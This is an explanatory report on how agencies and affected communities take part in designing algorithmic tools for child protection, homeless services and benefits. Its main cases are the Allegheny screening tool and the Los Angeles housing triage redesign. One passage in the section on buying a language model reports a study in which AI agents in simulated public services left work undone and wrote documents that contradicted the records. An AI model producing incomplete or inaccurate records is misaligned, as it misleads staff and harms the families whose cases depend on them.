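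In the proposed process, a facilitator picks topics and attendees and runs a workshop on some of the questions. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments, and announces how it will respond.

Community members may attend the workshop on social and legal questions, but this version is designed for conversations among an agency's staff. It therefore involves staff early, while most outsiders would join only after staff had written a recommendation. The agencies that helped were probably also more open to criticism than most, since only four of the 19 that the researchers contacted took part.

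Those agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. The web page for Kawakami, Coston and colleagues' *Situate AI Guidebook* offers a work-in-progress first version and lists no trial. It is therefore unclear whether the questions would lead an agency to drop a bad idea.

### Buying a language model

An agency that buys a general-purpose language model to summarise case notes or draft letters gets a product whose developer has already made many moral choices. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document on the values the company wants its model Claude to have, and states that the document directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI has a similar framework, the Model Spec. A housing department can instruct either company's model, but it can't rewrite the developer's document.

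Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that a *participatory ceiling* limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every purpose. One reason is that companies have little incentive to share control. Another is that such a model gives people nothing specific to judge. A teacher may have little to say about whether a model should put respect before clarity, but a lot to say about a tutoring program in their own classroom.

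The review includes an earlier Anthropic project in which about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. The developers kept the principles with high agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. That is reasonable for a general product, but public services have to settle such divisive questions, for example whether a flat should go to the applicant in most danger or the one it would help most.

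Developers have continued to ask for public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI is investing in more public feedback of this kind, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Even a survey of users this large misses people whom an agency assesses with Claude but who have never used it themselves. Both companies kept the final decision.

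In one version of the approach in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents, which play the public, governments and companies. In another, a single "Policy Writer" agent conducts all the interviews and then reasons alone. The approach could let very large numbers of people take part, but someone whose agent misrepresented them would not be there to object.

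A study of Canadian child welfare shows which choices remain after an agency has picked a model. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large agency that was worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a small Meta model run on local machines to protect the data, to judge whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed the family making progress on an activity in its service plan. The researchers compared the model's answers with their own.

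| Length of case | Irrelevant notes wrongly marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 38% | 13% |

The model did worse on the longer cases, where caseworkers would most want help. Some errors occurred because the researchers had removed names, which made it unclear which parent a note was about. A leading model of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes.

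Even with better models, people would still disagree about what counts as progress. One plan called for a professional mediator to help separated parents agree on custody, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly mediating between them over visits. The co-authors from the agency said that managers might consider this irrelevant to the plan, but that it could also count as progress, because caseworkers often go beyond their official duties to build trust with families. The parents may have had a third view, but the collaborators were researchers and agency staff, so the parents did not help settle the question.

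Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation closer to where people use the model. They add a layer, which they call the *subfloor*, between the general model and the particular tool. Organisations in one field share this layer. In their hypothetical example of medical transcription, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects and list the risks to test for. Each hospital's patients and staff then decide whether they want a transcription tool at all.

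Child-welfare agencies and parents' groups could similarly maintain a shared set of invented cases, with examples of good and bad summaries, and rerun the test whenever a vendor updated its model. They still could not change the model, but they would have specific results to judge and evidence for rejecting a product.

Staff may also start using a model before anyone formally decides to buy it. *Read and Ignore* (2026) cites a survey of British public-service professionals in which 45% said generative AI was used in their area of work, but only 32% reported clear guidance. In the paper's own tests, AI agents given open-ended instructions in four simulated public services rarely acted outside their mandate, but they left work undone and wrote documents that contradicted the records. Shared tests should look for both faults, since a missing fact in a case summary can matter as much to a family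 as a false one.

### Which laws require consultation

Laws on government AI more often require an agency to assess a system, or to let people challenge its decisions, than to consult anyone before building it. The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, comes closest to a duty to consult. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, it directs agencies to seek feedback from end users and the public "where appropriate" and to take it into account. That wording gives agencies discretion over when to seek feedback, and the end users may be agency staff rather than the people affected. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Allegheny County or homeless services in Los Angeles.

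Under the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could harm them and how humans will oversee the system. Public bodies can meet this duty without consulting anyone, although the Act's preamble encourages them to involve representatives of affected groups. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as welfare benefits and school admissions.

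Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before launching a system and to tell people how to challenge a decision. The assessment includes questions about consultation, but a department that has consulted no outsiders can still go ahead. The directive does not apply to the child-welfare agency that tested Llama, because a province regulates it.

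Britain's new safeguards give people a right to contest decisions, but not to be consulted about the system. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, a data-protection law, has applied since 5 February 2026. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that the article covers significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. People can get information about such a decision, respond to it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. DWP employees make every decision to refuse an advance, so the article probably does not cover those refusals.

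Huq argues that an older rule can fill part of this gap. Since a 1976 judgment about grammar schools in Tameside, public authorities have had to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Huq's argument is that officials who rely heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore check whether the system is suitable and reliable. But judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Even if they accept the argument, a department might satisfy them with good test results, without speaking to any claimants.

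## Holding workshops and interviews with affected people

Few laws require agencies to consult the people they score, so much of the evidence about those people's views comes from researchers who invited a few dozen of them to a workshop or an interview. Some of the most detailed studies are about child protection in the United States, and several of these grew out of concern about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

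### How a workshop runs

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, in groups of four to seven. Fourteen were parents who had been through the child-protection system, 20 worked for an agency or had trained in child social work, and some fit both descriptions.

Each session lasted about 90 minutes. The lead researcher spent ten minutes explaining, with two diagrams, how developers train a risk model on past records and where in a case staff use it. The group then talked for an hour about what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the pros and cons of risk models, and how workers should act in such a system. In the last 20 minutes, everyone wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agencies, shared two of them and helped make a joint list. They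 did not have to agree on the list.

Open questions let people raise whatever matters to them. A *scenario* ties the discussion to a particular choice, which makes the answers easier for a developer to use. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, used scenarios in workshops with 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers. One scenario was about a young mother to whom an agency might offer support. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides by one of the researchers (Chouldechova, 2020), reports that participants approved of offering her home visits. They considered it threatening to tell her that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child, and more threatening to say 4 in 5. They completely opposed mentioning a statistical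 tool. Varying the message showed that they objected to the score rather than the help.

After a workshop or interview, researchers transcribe the recording, give each point a short label, and group similar labels into themes. Stapleton's team attached more than 1,000 labels to 10.5 hours of discussion. The researchers choose which themes to publish, so readers see only the researchers' selection of what people said.

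To reduce conflict and imbalances of power, Stapleton's team held two of its workshops for parents only and had leaders of a parents' organisation help run them. The researchers asked whether participants had ever faced an investigation, but did not ask them to describe it.

### What a small group can show

A small group is good at revealing that a problem exists. If 10% of families have had a certain bad experience with an agency, a random group of 12 has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 35 has a 97% chance. Small groups are much worse at showing how common a problem is. In Stapleton's survey, 19 of 32 participants disagreed that current risk models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Even if those 32 people had been a random sample, the true share who disagreed could plausibly be from 42% to 76%.

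The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and through an organisation for affected parents, so the sample was not random. The organisation's members have probably thought harder about the system's faults than most. The researchers excluded anyone under 18, and only one participant was a former foster youth. They therefore heard a lot about needless investigations and very little from people whom an agency had failed to protect as children.

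Workshops also don't oblige anyone to act on what participants say. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that working independently let them ask whether agencies should use risk models at all, but left agencies with no reason to listen. Researchers who work with an agency have more influence over the system, usually within limits the agency has set.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which calls to its child-protection hotline to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, so the tool's score can affect only the other calls, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of the total.

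For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses the county's linked records on the people named in the call, including earlier child-protection cases, time in jail and birth records. Some versions have also used mental-health and public-benefits records. The tool does not use race as a variable. The first version included a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate.

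The county's databases contain hundreds of facts about a family, which a screener can hardly weigh during a call. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the score is supposed to help when the caller's information is incomplete or inconclusive. The software converts the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and gives the household the highest score of any child in it. A score of 20 means a child's estimated risk is in the top 5% of the developers' test data, but fewer than half of the children with that score were later removed from their homes.

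The screener gathers information, recommends whether to investigate, runs the tool and passes the case to a supervisor, who decides. If any score is 18 or above and there is a child under 16, the county investigates unless the supervisor overrides the tool. Supervisors overrode it for 21% of such children in the first two years. The tool recommends no investigation for some low-scoring households. For the rest, staff see the score and use their judgment. The investigators who later visit the family do not see the score.

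*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool in the present tense and calls the third version the most recent. The county adopted that version in July 2019 and the paper's data end that September, so its results are weak evidence of how staff use the tool today.

### The design choices critics dispute

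The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained data and model weights from the county and audited the version in use in 2021. The ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, begins with a footnote in which the developers called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". Such a threshold can determine whether a parent's mental-health history counts against the family. The audit focuses on three choices.

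One is the use of the highest score in the household. If a call concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5 whose siblings score 10 and 18, the family is labelled "high risk" because of a child the caller may not have mentioned. In the developers' test data, this rule would have labelled 33% of households with a black member high risk and 20% of the others, although individual children's scores were distributed similarly in the two groups. Family size did not explain the difference. The county's existing policy of assessing every child in the home is a good reason to score them all, but staff could follow it just as well if they saw each child's score separately.

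Another choice is to use as many records as possible. In 27% of households with a black member, someone had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. The developers judged the model mainly by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Guessing would give 0.5. When the ACLU retrained the model without the probation records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the records added almost nothing by the developers' main measure.

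The third is the use of facts that a parent can never change, such as whether they have ever been in the county jail or eligible for certain public benefits. Jail history affected 65% of households with a black member and 40% of the others. Dropping all these facts also left the AUC at 0.737. But in calls involving five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations shrank only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so most of that gap must have other causes. The audit therefore makes a stronger case for giving families a way to leave their past behind than for dropping these facts as a remedy for the disparity.

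### The county's case and the parents' answers

The county commissioned an ethical review of the tool by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, published in 2017, and an independent evaluation of the tool's effects. Dare and Gambrill, as the ACLU quotes them, called predictive risk models "more accurate than any alternative" and "more transparent than alternatives". They also noted that people in the county's databases may have no way to opt out. In its response, the county defended the tool as more accurate and inherently more transparent than its existing methods.

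Comparing the tool with unaided staff is reasonable, because staff make mistakes and are hard to audit. But "accurate" here means good at predicting child removals, which are decisions by the agency and the courts. A parent who believes the agency removes too many children will not be reassured by a model that predicts those removals well.

Brown and colleagues' main conclusion was that people were uncomfortable with algorithms in child protection largely because they distrusted the existing system. They recommended greater transparency and better communication. Two members of the research team, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had helped develop the Allegheny tool.

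Stapleton's participants thought better communication would miss the point. In the survey, 26 of them did not trust child-protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. They expected risk models to draw more poor, black and Latino families into a system that punished parents more readily than it supported them. Caseworkers made many of the same criticisms as parents, and also worried that managers would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child then died. (Caseworkers who volunteer for such a study may well be more critical than their colleagues.)

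People who have been inside the system can also see the same facts very differently. A risk model uses six earlier cases as evidence about the parents, but the head of a private child-welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, thought they showed that the system had failed to help on six occasions: "It's measuring the system". This is a substantive objection to the choice of data, and making it required no knowledge of statistics.

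Participants also proposed that agencies use data to evaluate their own services and foster homes, or to give teachers and others who must report suspected neglect a tool that suggests when *not* to call. Some suggested using predictions to direct childcare or cash to families, but others feared that accepting help would put them under surveillance. Many preferred changes that need no model, such as smaller caseloads and better training. Most of these ideas would not fit in a workshop about how to word a score, which may explain why the two studies reached such different recommendations.

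Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked more directly about fairness measures in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. They interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had worked in the field, and four parents, whom they recruited through social media and parents' groups. Each participant spent about 90 minutes with an interactive display of artificial cases modelled on Allegheny's data. Participants compared pairs of children, said whether the two should get the same prediction, and looked at how the algorithm treated different groups.

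The interviewers asked whether a fair algorithm should satisfy each of three conditions for five traits, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants supported equal rates of false positives and false negatives in 67% of their answers, equal shares of high-risk predictions in 43%, and leaving the trait out of the model in 42%. These percentages are less precise than they look, since the 67% came from eight of the 12 people, who gave the same answer for every trait. The group split evenly over whether the algorithm should consider race, because some thought this would build in prejudice and others thought it could correct for it.

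The options did not include equal predictive value, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, so the answers do not show what participants would have given up to equalise the error rates. Many said they would accept unequal accuracy between groups if the alternative was lower accuracy overall. Participants seldom agreed about pairs of individual children, and some felt overwhelmed when the cases differed in many ways. The interviews are therefore a better guide to people's reasons than to which formula the county should adopt.

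### The dispute over the 20-point gap

In 2022 an overlapping team compared the county's real decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the score alone decides, and every child with a score of 15 or more is investigated (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). The figures cover only calls on which staff had a choice.

| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
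|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical, same period) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Staff thus reduced the gap to less than half of what it would have been under the hypothetical rule. To find out how, the researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. They found that staff considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, gives the example of a worker who checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term from ten years ago was irrelevant. The interviews took place at least three years after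 the decisions in the table, so they suggest an explanation but don't prove it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work without human supervision. They compare decisions before and after its introduction, using calls from 2010 to 2019. They find that the tool reduced the gap in investigations, initially about 11 points, by 3.3 points. Most of this reduction was among the highest-scoring calls, which the county investigates by default. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, which is a reason to read the paper carefully but does not refute it.

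The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the table also shows a smaller gap after the tool's introduction than before it. For a county deciding whether to keep the tool, the relevant comparison is with unaided staff. The 20-point figure matters if a county is considering automating the decision to save money, or presses its staff to follow the score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 15 makes the contrast especially large, but the gap was smaller for staff than for the tool alone at every cut-off they tested from 10 upwards.

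The racial gap narrowed in quite different ways in the two papers. In the table, the investigation rate rose by about nine points for black children and 12 for white children. In the simplest comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the rate hardly changed for calls about white children and fell by about four points for calls about black children. The papers use different starting dates, and one counts children while the other counts calls. Someone who considers investigations harmful would welcome the second pattern and dislike the first, even though the gap shrinks in both.

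Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer false positives and false negatives for both groups, but they define these errors by whether a removal followed. Like the ethical review's claim about accuracy, this result will persuade only people who trust the removal decisions.

### Comics about a housing score

Kuo, Jones and colleagues studied a tool that ranks homeless people for housing (*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, 2023). They give it a pseudonym, but the technical reports they cite are Allegheny County's. The tool predicts whether someone who stays homeless for the next year will visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental hospital at public expense, or go to jail. It combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and the score determines which waiting list the person joins. The county adopted the tool partly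 to spare applicants a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had exchanged sex for money.

The researchers met separately with 21 people: 12 who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers. Many homeless people have trouble reading long documents, so the researchers turned the technical reports into eight short comics, each about one part of the design, such as the training data or the outcomes to predict. Each comic presented a choice and left a panel blank. Participants suggested what should happen, discussed anonymous answers from people in the other groups, and then saw what the county had done. Because the meetings were separate, homeless people could disagree with county workers without having to face them.

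One service provider thought the predicted outcomes captured costs to powerful institutions better than harm to people on the street. Other participants pointed out that someone may go to an emergency room to get warm, while a much sicker person has moved into a tent and stopped going. As one county worker put it, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". People who avoid hospitals because staff once mistreated them would also get lower scores. The county could test whether the scores produce such false negatives by comparing them with outreach workers' assessments.

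County workers said managers had discouraged them from overriding the score and had not told them how the tool calculated it. Several participants learned about this from the comics. One homeless participant planned to send the county updated medical documents, and some service providers asked it for improvements. Staff and providers remembered some consultation before the launch but no follow-up. There was considerable scepticism inside the county that people without technical training could comment usefully on the tool, but the interviews are good evidence that they can.

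*AI Failure Cards* (2024), by Ningjing Tang and several of the same researchers, focused on coping with a system's mistakes rather than criticising its design. The researchers used illustrated cards to explain how AI in homeless services can fail, then asked people how they already dealt with such failures and what support they wanted. This approach is useful because affected people often have to work around a faulty score long before anyone fixes it, but it can also shift the work of fixing the system onto the people it has harmed.

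Almost all of this research is American, and ideas about who deserves help differ between countries. The sociologist Petra Ahrweiler, of the University of Mainz, led a project called AI FORA that studied how public bodies assess people for social benefits in countries including Germany, India, China and the United States. The project combined case studies and computer simulations with workshops and games for stakeholders, including vulnerable groups. It started from the premise that fairness in distributing benefits depends on the society, so a tool designed around one country's priorities may be unfair in another. Local workshops can bring out those priorities, though a local majority may also want to exclude an unpopular minority.

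### Why people question the purpose

When researchers ask how to design a tool, participants often reply that it should not exist or that it addresses the wrong problem. The research methods explain some of these objections. Stapleton's team asked about an ideal system before asking about risk models, and people in later workshops could read comments from earlier ones. But Brown's team, which worked with an agency and asked about specific design choices, also heard objections to the whole system. Kuo's team left the question of purpose until last, and some participants still rejected ranking people for housing, arguing that everyone has a right to it.

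Explaining a score plainly can also lead people to question what the agency does with it. Explaining the Allegheny tool means saying that it predicts removals and that a high score leads to an investigation. People who have been investigated know what that involves. One mother in Stapleton's study had called a domestic-violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and took her child. A better-calibrated score would not have changed how the agency responded to her call.

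The deepest disagreement is probably about what to compare the tool with. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare it with staff screening calls without a score, which is the right test for a county that will keep screening calls in much the same way. Many participants compared it with spending the money on housing, childcare or better-trained staff. A tool can pass the first test and fail the second, and adjusting its variables or threshold will not settle which test is appropriate.

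People also objected to different things. Two workers in Stapleton's study wanted to abolish the child-protection system but keep the tools, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the tools. A staff member who licensed services for a public agency agreed that discrimination needed larger reforms, but thought that models with the right data could reduce some bias "in the meantime".

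## Working with a community advisory board: the Los Angeles housing triage tool

Most of the people in those workshops were commenting on tools that agencies had already built, and nobody had to act on their comments. Los Angeles involved people earlier and for longer. Between March 2020 and May 2023, a board made up mostly of people who had been homeless helped researchers redesign the questionnaire that the region used to rank single adults for supportive housing. The researchers documented the project in enough detail to trace how the board's choices affected the form's scoring and to see which choices other people made.

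### The old questionnaire

Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required places that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Los Angeles used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). Case managers asked clients 35 questions about hospital visits, debts, drug use, exchanging sex for money and other topics, then added up a score from 0 to 17. The designers recommended considering people with 8 or more points for permanent supportive housing, people with 4 to 7 for temporary help with rent, and the rest for services only.

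One of those designers, the consultancy OrgCode, describes field-testing the questions with hundreds of people who had been homeless. Their participation did not prevent racial disparities in the scores. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, the project's final report from the USC Center for AI in Society, cites a 2019 analysis of four communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington in which people of colour were 32% less likely than white people to get a high score. In the project's 2020 survey of 45 Los Angeles service providers, 13% thought the questionnaire worked "very well" for white clients and 6% thought so for black clients. In December 2020, OrgCode advised communities to phase it out. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, later found that black people in Los Angeles had been scored as less vulnerable than white people year after year.

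Lower scores for one group do not prove bias, because that group could be in less danger. The researchers needed to compare the scores with what happened to people afterwards, and somebody had to decide which events to count.

### The board and the planning group

The researchers, mainly from the University of Southern California and UCLA, emailed application forms to 57 people, received 47 applications and picked 21. They gave priority to people who had been homeless and to racial, gender and sexual minorities, and they wanted a spread of ages and districts. The board settled at 20 members, one of whom co-chaired it with a researcher. By the project's count, 73% of members had been homeless, 59% worked for homeless services and 32% worked for public agencies.

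These categories overlap, so at least about a third of the members had both been homeless and worked in services. They could explain the interview both as clients and as staff, which is an advantage for rewriting it. But someone with a career in the system may see the interview differently from someone who is sleeping outside now.

A separate planning group of about 15 people represented the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), county departments, funders, researchers and the committee on black homelessness whose 2018 report had called for the study. It met about four times a year.

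| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Aims of the project | LAHSA, the funders and a policy institute |
| Which questionnaire to revise first | Guided by the planning group |
| Outcome to predict | Board and planning group, from options the researchers prepared |
| Measures of accuracy and fairness | Researchers |
| How much accuracy to trade for fairness | Researchers, who then took the results to both groups |
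| Number of questions | Researchers, after both groups objected to a shorter form |
| Wording | Board, by vote and then by consensus with the researchers |
| Whether and how to use the form | LAHSA and its partners |

On Arnstein's ladder, the board was close to partnership on the outcome and the wording, but nearer to consultation on the fairness formula. It could not require anyone to adopt the form.

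### Choosing what to predict

In June 2021 the researchers asked the board what the score should predict. They had prepared five options, all of which had to be identifiable in existing records. Deaths were the gravest outcome, but the records covered only some of them, and the people in those records were much more likely to be white than the system's clients. Enrolment in street outreach captured only part of what it means to lack stable housing. Long-term homelessness was hard to identify because so much data was missing, and defining a return to homelessness after receiving help required complicated rules.

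The board and the planning group chose the fifth option, a list of adverse events. A person counts as vulnerable if at least one of these happens within two years of the assessment:

- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility
- an episode of crisis care at a county mental-health facility
- a jail booking or a period of probation
- a diagnosis of substance use disorder at a county facility
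- a death that the medical examiner records.

Carroll (2023), in *New report combines social work and artificial intelligence to address racial bias*, reports that people in these discussions repeatedly gave similar answers. They thought that without housing, those at high risk would end up in emergency rooms, on psychiatric holds or dead.

The list reflects those fears well, but the model treats every item as equal. One emergency room visit counts as much as a death, and ten visits count no more than one. The list also captures contact with county institutions better than it captures need, the same problem people found with the housing score in Kuo and colleagues' comics. Someone who goes to a private hospital, for example, may have no adverse event on record.

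Jail bookings also depend on policing, so they can count against black defendants in a sentencing score. In the housing tool, they could move black clients up the list. That would be better for those clients, but policing is still a strange reason to house one person before another.

Some people in the records had received housing, which may have kept them out of hospital, so the researchers also had to deal with the fault that Zhang and Coston found in so many AI-written programs. They estimated what would have happened to each of these people without housing, based on similar people in the same district who had not received it. Skipping this step could have understated the risk to black clients in particular, since they had received housing more often than others. The method assumes that the records contain everything relevant about who got housing, but the results barely changed when the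 researchers instead assumed that housing had no effect or a much larger effect.

### From 35 questions to nine, and then to 19

The researchers had 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people, made between July 2015 and October 2018. They used about two-thirds of the assessments to build the new form and kept 24,398 for the final test. The model is a weighted sum of yes-or-no answers. The researchers multiplied the weights by 100 and rounded them to whole points, which a case manager can add up on paper.

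The first version used only nine of the old questions. Both groups thought this was too few and left out important subjects. The researchers then refitted the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the data and listed every question that received weight in at least one run. This gave 19 questions, each worth at least one point.

The ten extra questions made no meaningful difference to accuracy or fairness. They may still have been worth adding, because case managers and clients are unlikely to trust a form that seems to leave out most of what matters in a homeless person's life. However, they make an interview on painful subjects longer. The groups' influence was also limited because the list contained only questions that the data had supported at least once. The final form no longer includes questions about whether someone has been attacked since becoming homeless, or whether a mental-health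 problem would make it hard to live alone.

The model gave 14 points for a recent stay in custody and between 1 and 3 for other questions. The researchers thought that such an outlier would make the form less credible, so they tried every value from 0 to 14 and settled on 5, which is still the largest number on the form.

### How accurate the score is

Like the developers of the Allegheny tool, the project measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the probability that someone who later had an adverse event scored higher than someone who did not. The old questionnaire had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance (0.5). Reweighting the questions for accuracy alone raised it to 0.64. The final version, which was also adjusted for fairness, had an AUC of 0.60.

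An AUC of 0.60 is weak. Given one person who later had an adverse event and one who did not, the form still ranks them in the wrong order about four times in ten. The improvement is easier to see at the front of the queue, where 57% of the highest-scoring tenth later had an adverse event, compared with 49% under the old scoring. The other 43% had no recorded event.

A model that also used county records, with about 100 variables, reached 0.83. This suggests that a short questionnaire leaves out much useful information. But some of that advantage is circular, because past contact with county hospitals and jails predicts future contact well.

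### Closing the racial gap

The researchers' work on fairness focused on false negatives, because a vulnerable person with a low score may lose the chance of a flat. But false positives can have the same effect when flats are scarce, since a flat that goes to someone at low risk is one that someone at high risk does not get.

An ordinary false negative rate requires a threshold, and the researchers wanted a measure that covered the whole range of scores. They used the *generalised false negative rate* (GFNR). If p is the predicted probability of an adverse event and Y = 1 means that the event happened, then

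GFNR = E[1 − p | Y = 1].

The generalised false negative rate (GFNR) is the average amount by which the model's predictions fell short of 100% for people who turned out to be vulnerable. Suppose three people later had an adverse event and the model had given them probabilities of 70%, 40% and 10%. The shortfalls are 30%, 60% and 90%, so the GFNR is 60%. If the GFNR is higher for black clients than for white ones, vulnerable black clients got lower scores on average. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an equal GFNR across groups and two other conditions cannot normally all hold together, so the project had to accept that other measures would differ between groups.

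| | Old questionnaire | Reweighted for accuracy only | Final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GFNR, white clients | about 54% | 55.4% | 60.6% |
| GFNR, black clients | 60.0% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| GFNR, Latino clients | 57.3% | 55.1% | 60.8% |
| Black–white gap | 5.9 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Latino–white gap | 3.2 points | −0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The old questionnaire was therefore biased by this measure, since black and Latino clients who went on to have an adverse event had received lower scores. The final form almost removes both gaps. Surprisingly, the figure for black clients rose slightly rather than falling, while the figure for white clients rose by more than six points.

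This probably makes the new form look worse than it is. Taken literally, it would mean that the new form identifies vulnerable people of every group less well than the old one. But the new form ranks people better, and queue position depends on how a person ranks against everyone else. The levels also depend on how each set of scores translates into probabilities. A small gap is not much of an achievement by itself. A form that gave everybody the same score would have no gap and be useless, so the gap has to be read together with the AUC.

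Reweighting for accuracy alone had already removed more than half of the black–white gap, but it also created new gaps, including one of 3.8 points that disadvantaged people aged 60 and over. The reweighting had raised the AUC by 0.10, and removing the new gaps and most of the remaining racial gaps lowered it by 0.04. That reduction makes the queue less accurate for everyone, which harms vulnerable people of all races. The researchers set the goals themselves (an AUC above 0.60 and gaps below one point) and then asked the board and planning group for their views.

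The researchers altered the training data. After fitting an ordinary model, they changed some records in the advantaged group from an adverse event to no event where the predicted risk was low, and some in the disadvantaged group from no event to an event where the predicted risk was high. They then fitted the model again. They repeated this with different numbers of altered records until the results met their goals, always testing against the true outcomes. The form still gives the same points for the same answers whatever the client's race, so the alterations only shift weight from some questions to others. The technique is established, but anyone defending the form to a client who lost a place in the queue would have to explain that it was based partly on records its makers had deliberately changed.

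### Rewriting the questions

The board had its greatest influence on the wording of the questions. In five 90-minute sessions in the summer of 2021, and more that autumn, members looked for questions that were unclear, invasive or likely to revive a trauma. They rewrote these and voted online for the versions they preferred. Then they role-played interviews with one another, and the researchers kept revising the questions until everyone agreed.

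Board members also helped change how case managers conduct the triage interview, drawing on interviews with about 30 providers and clients. Under the changes, case managers should not use the form at a first meeting. They should find a private place, ask whether the client would prefer an interviewer of their own race, gender or sexual orientation, and offer a break after the hardest questions.

Some of the new wording changes what a question measures. The old questionnaire asked how often someone had been homeless in the past three years, and the new one asks whether they have been "unsheltered" two or more times. A person who moved between shelters could now answer no. A question about misusing or selling medication now covers only selling it. The points for each answer, however, come from responses to the old questions. The researchers expected better interviews to raise scores even for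 people whose circumstances had not changed. If one group becomes more candid than another, the racial gaps could reopen.

This matters most for the question about detention, which carries the most points. Eric Rice, who led the project, gives the hypothetical example of a black man who hides a criminal history because he thinks it will hurt his chances, when it would raise his priority. The new form includes a promise that clients will not be punished for honest answers about coercion, drinking, drugs and selling medication, but it has no such promise beside the detention question.

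In the summer of 2022, 18 case managers from nine agencies tried the form with 36 clients who had taken the old questionnaire within the past year. After seeing the results, the board and planning group asked for more Black, older and transgender clients, and the researchers added 13, for a total of 49. Nearly all the clients (98%) were comfortable with the process, and 90% thought the questions gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Of the 30 who remembered taking the old questionnaire, 55% thought the new form was better. Case managers liked the new form's length, about 20 minutes on average, though some found the script robotic.

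Those are good results for an interview about violence, drugs and self-harm, even considering that the project paid the participants. The pilot shows that people found the new form acceptable, but the researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so the form's accuracy with the new wording remains untested.

### From a score to a flat

The planning group asked for a cut-off, and the researchers recommended flagging people who scored 17 or more as a priority for supportive housing, without excluding anyone who scored lower. In past data, this would have flagged about 5% of those assessed, whereas more than 60% had reached the old threshold of 8. The researchers warned against a lower cut-off because the gains in fairness shrink below 17.

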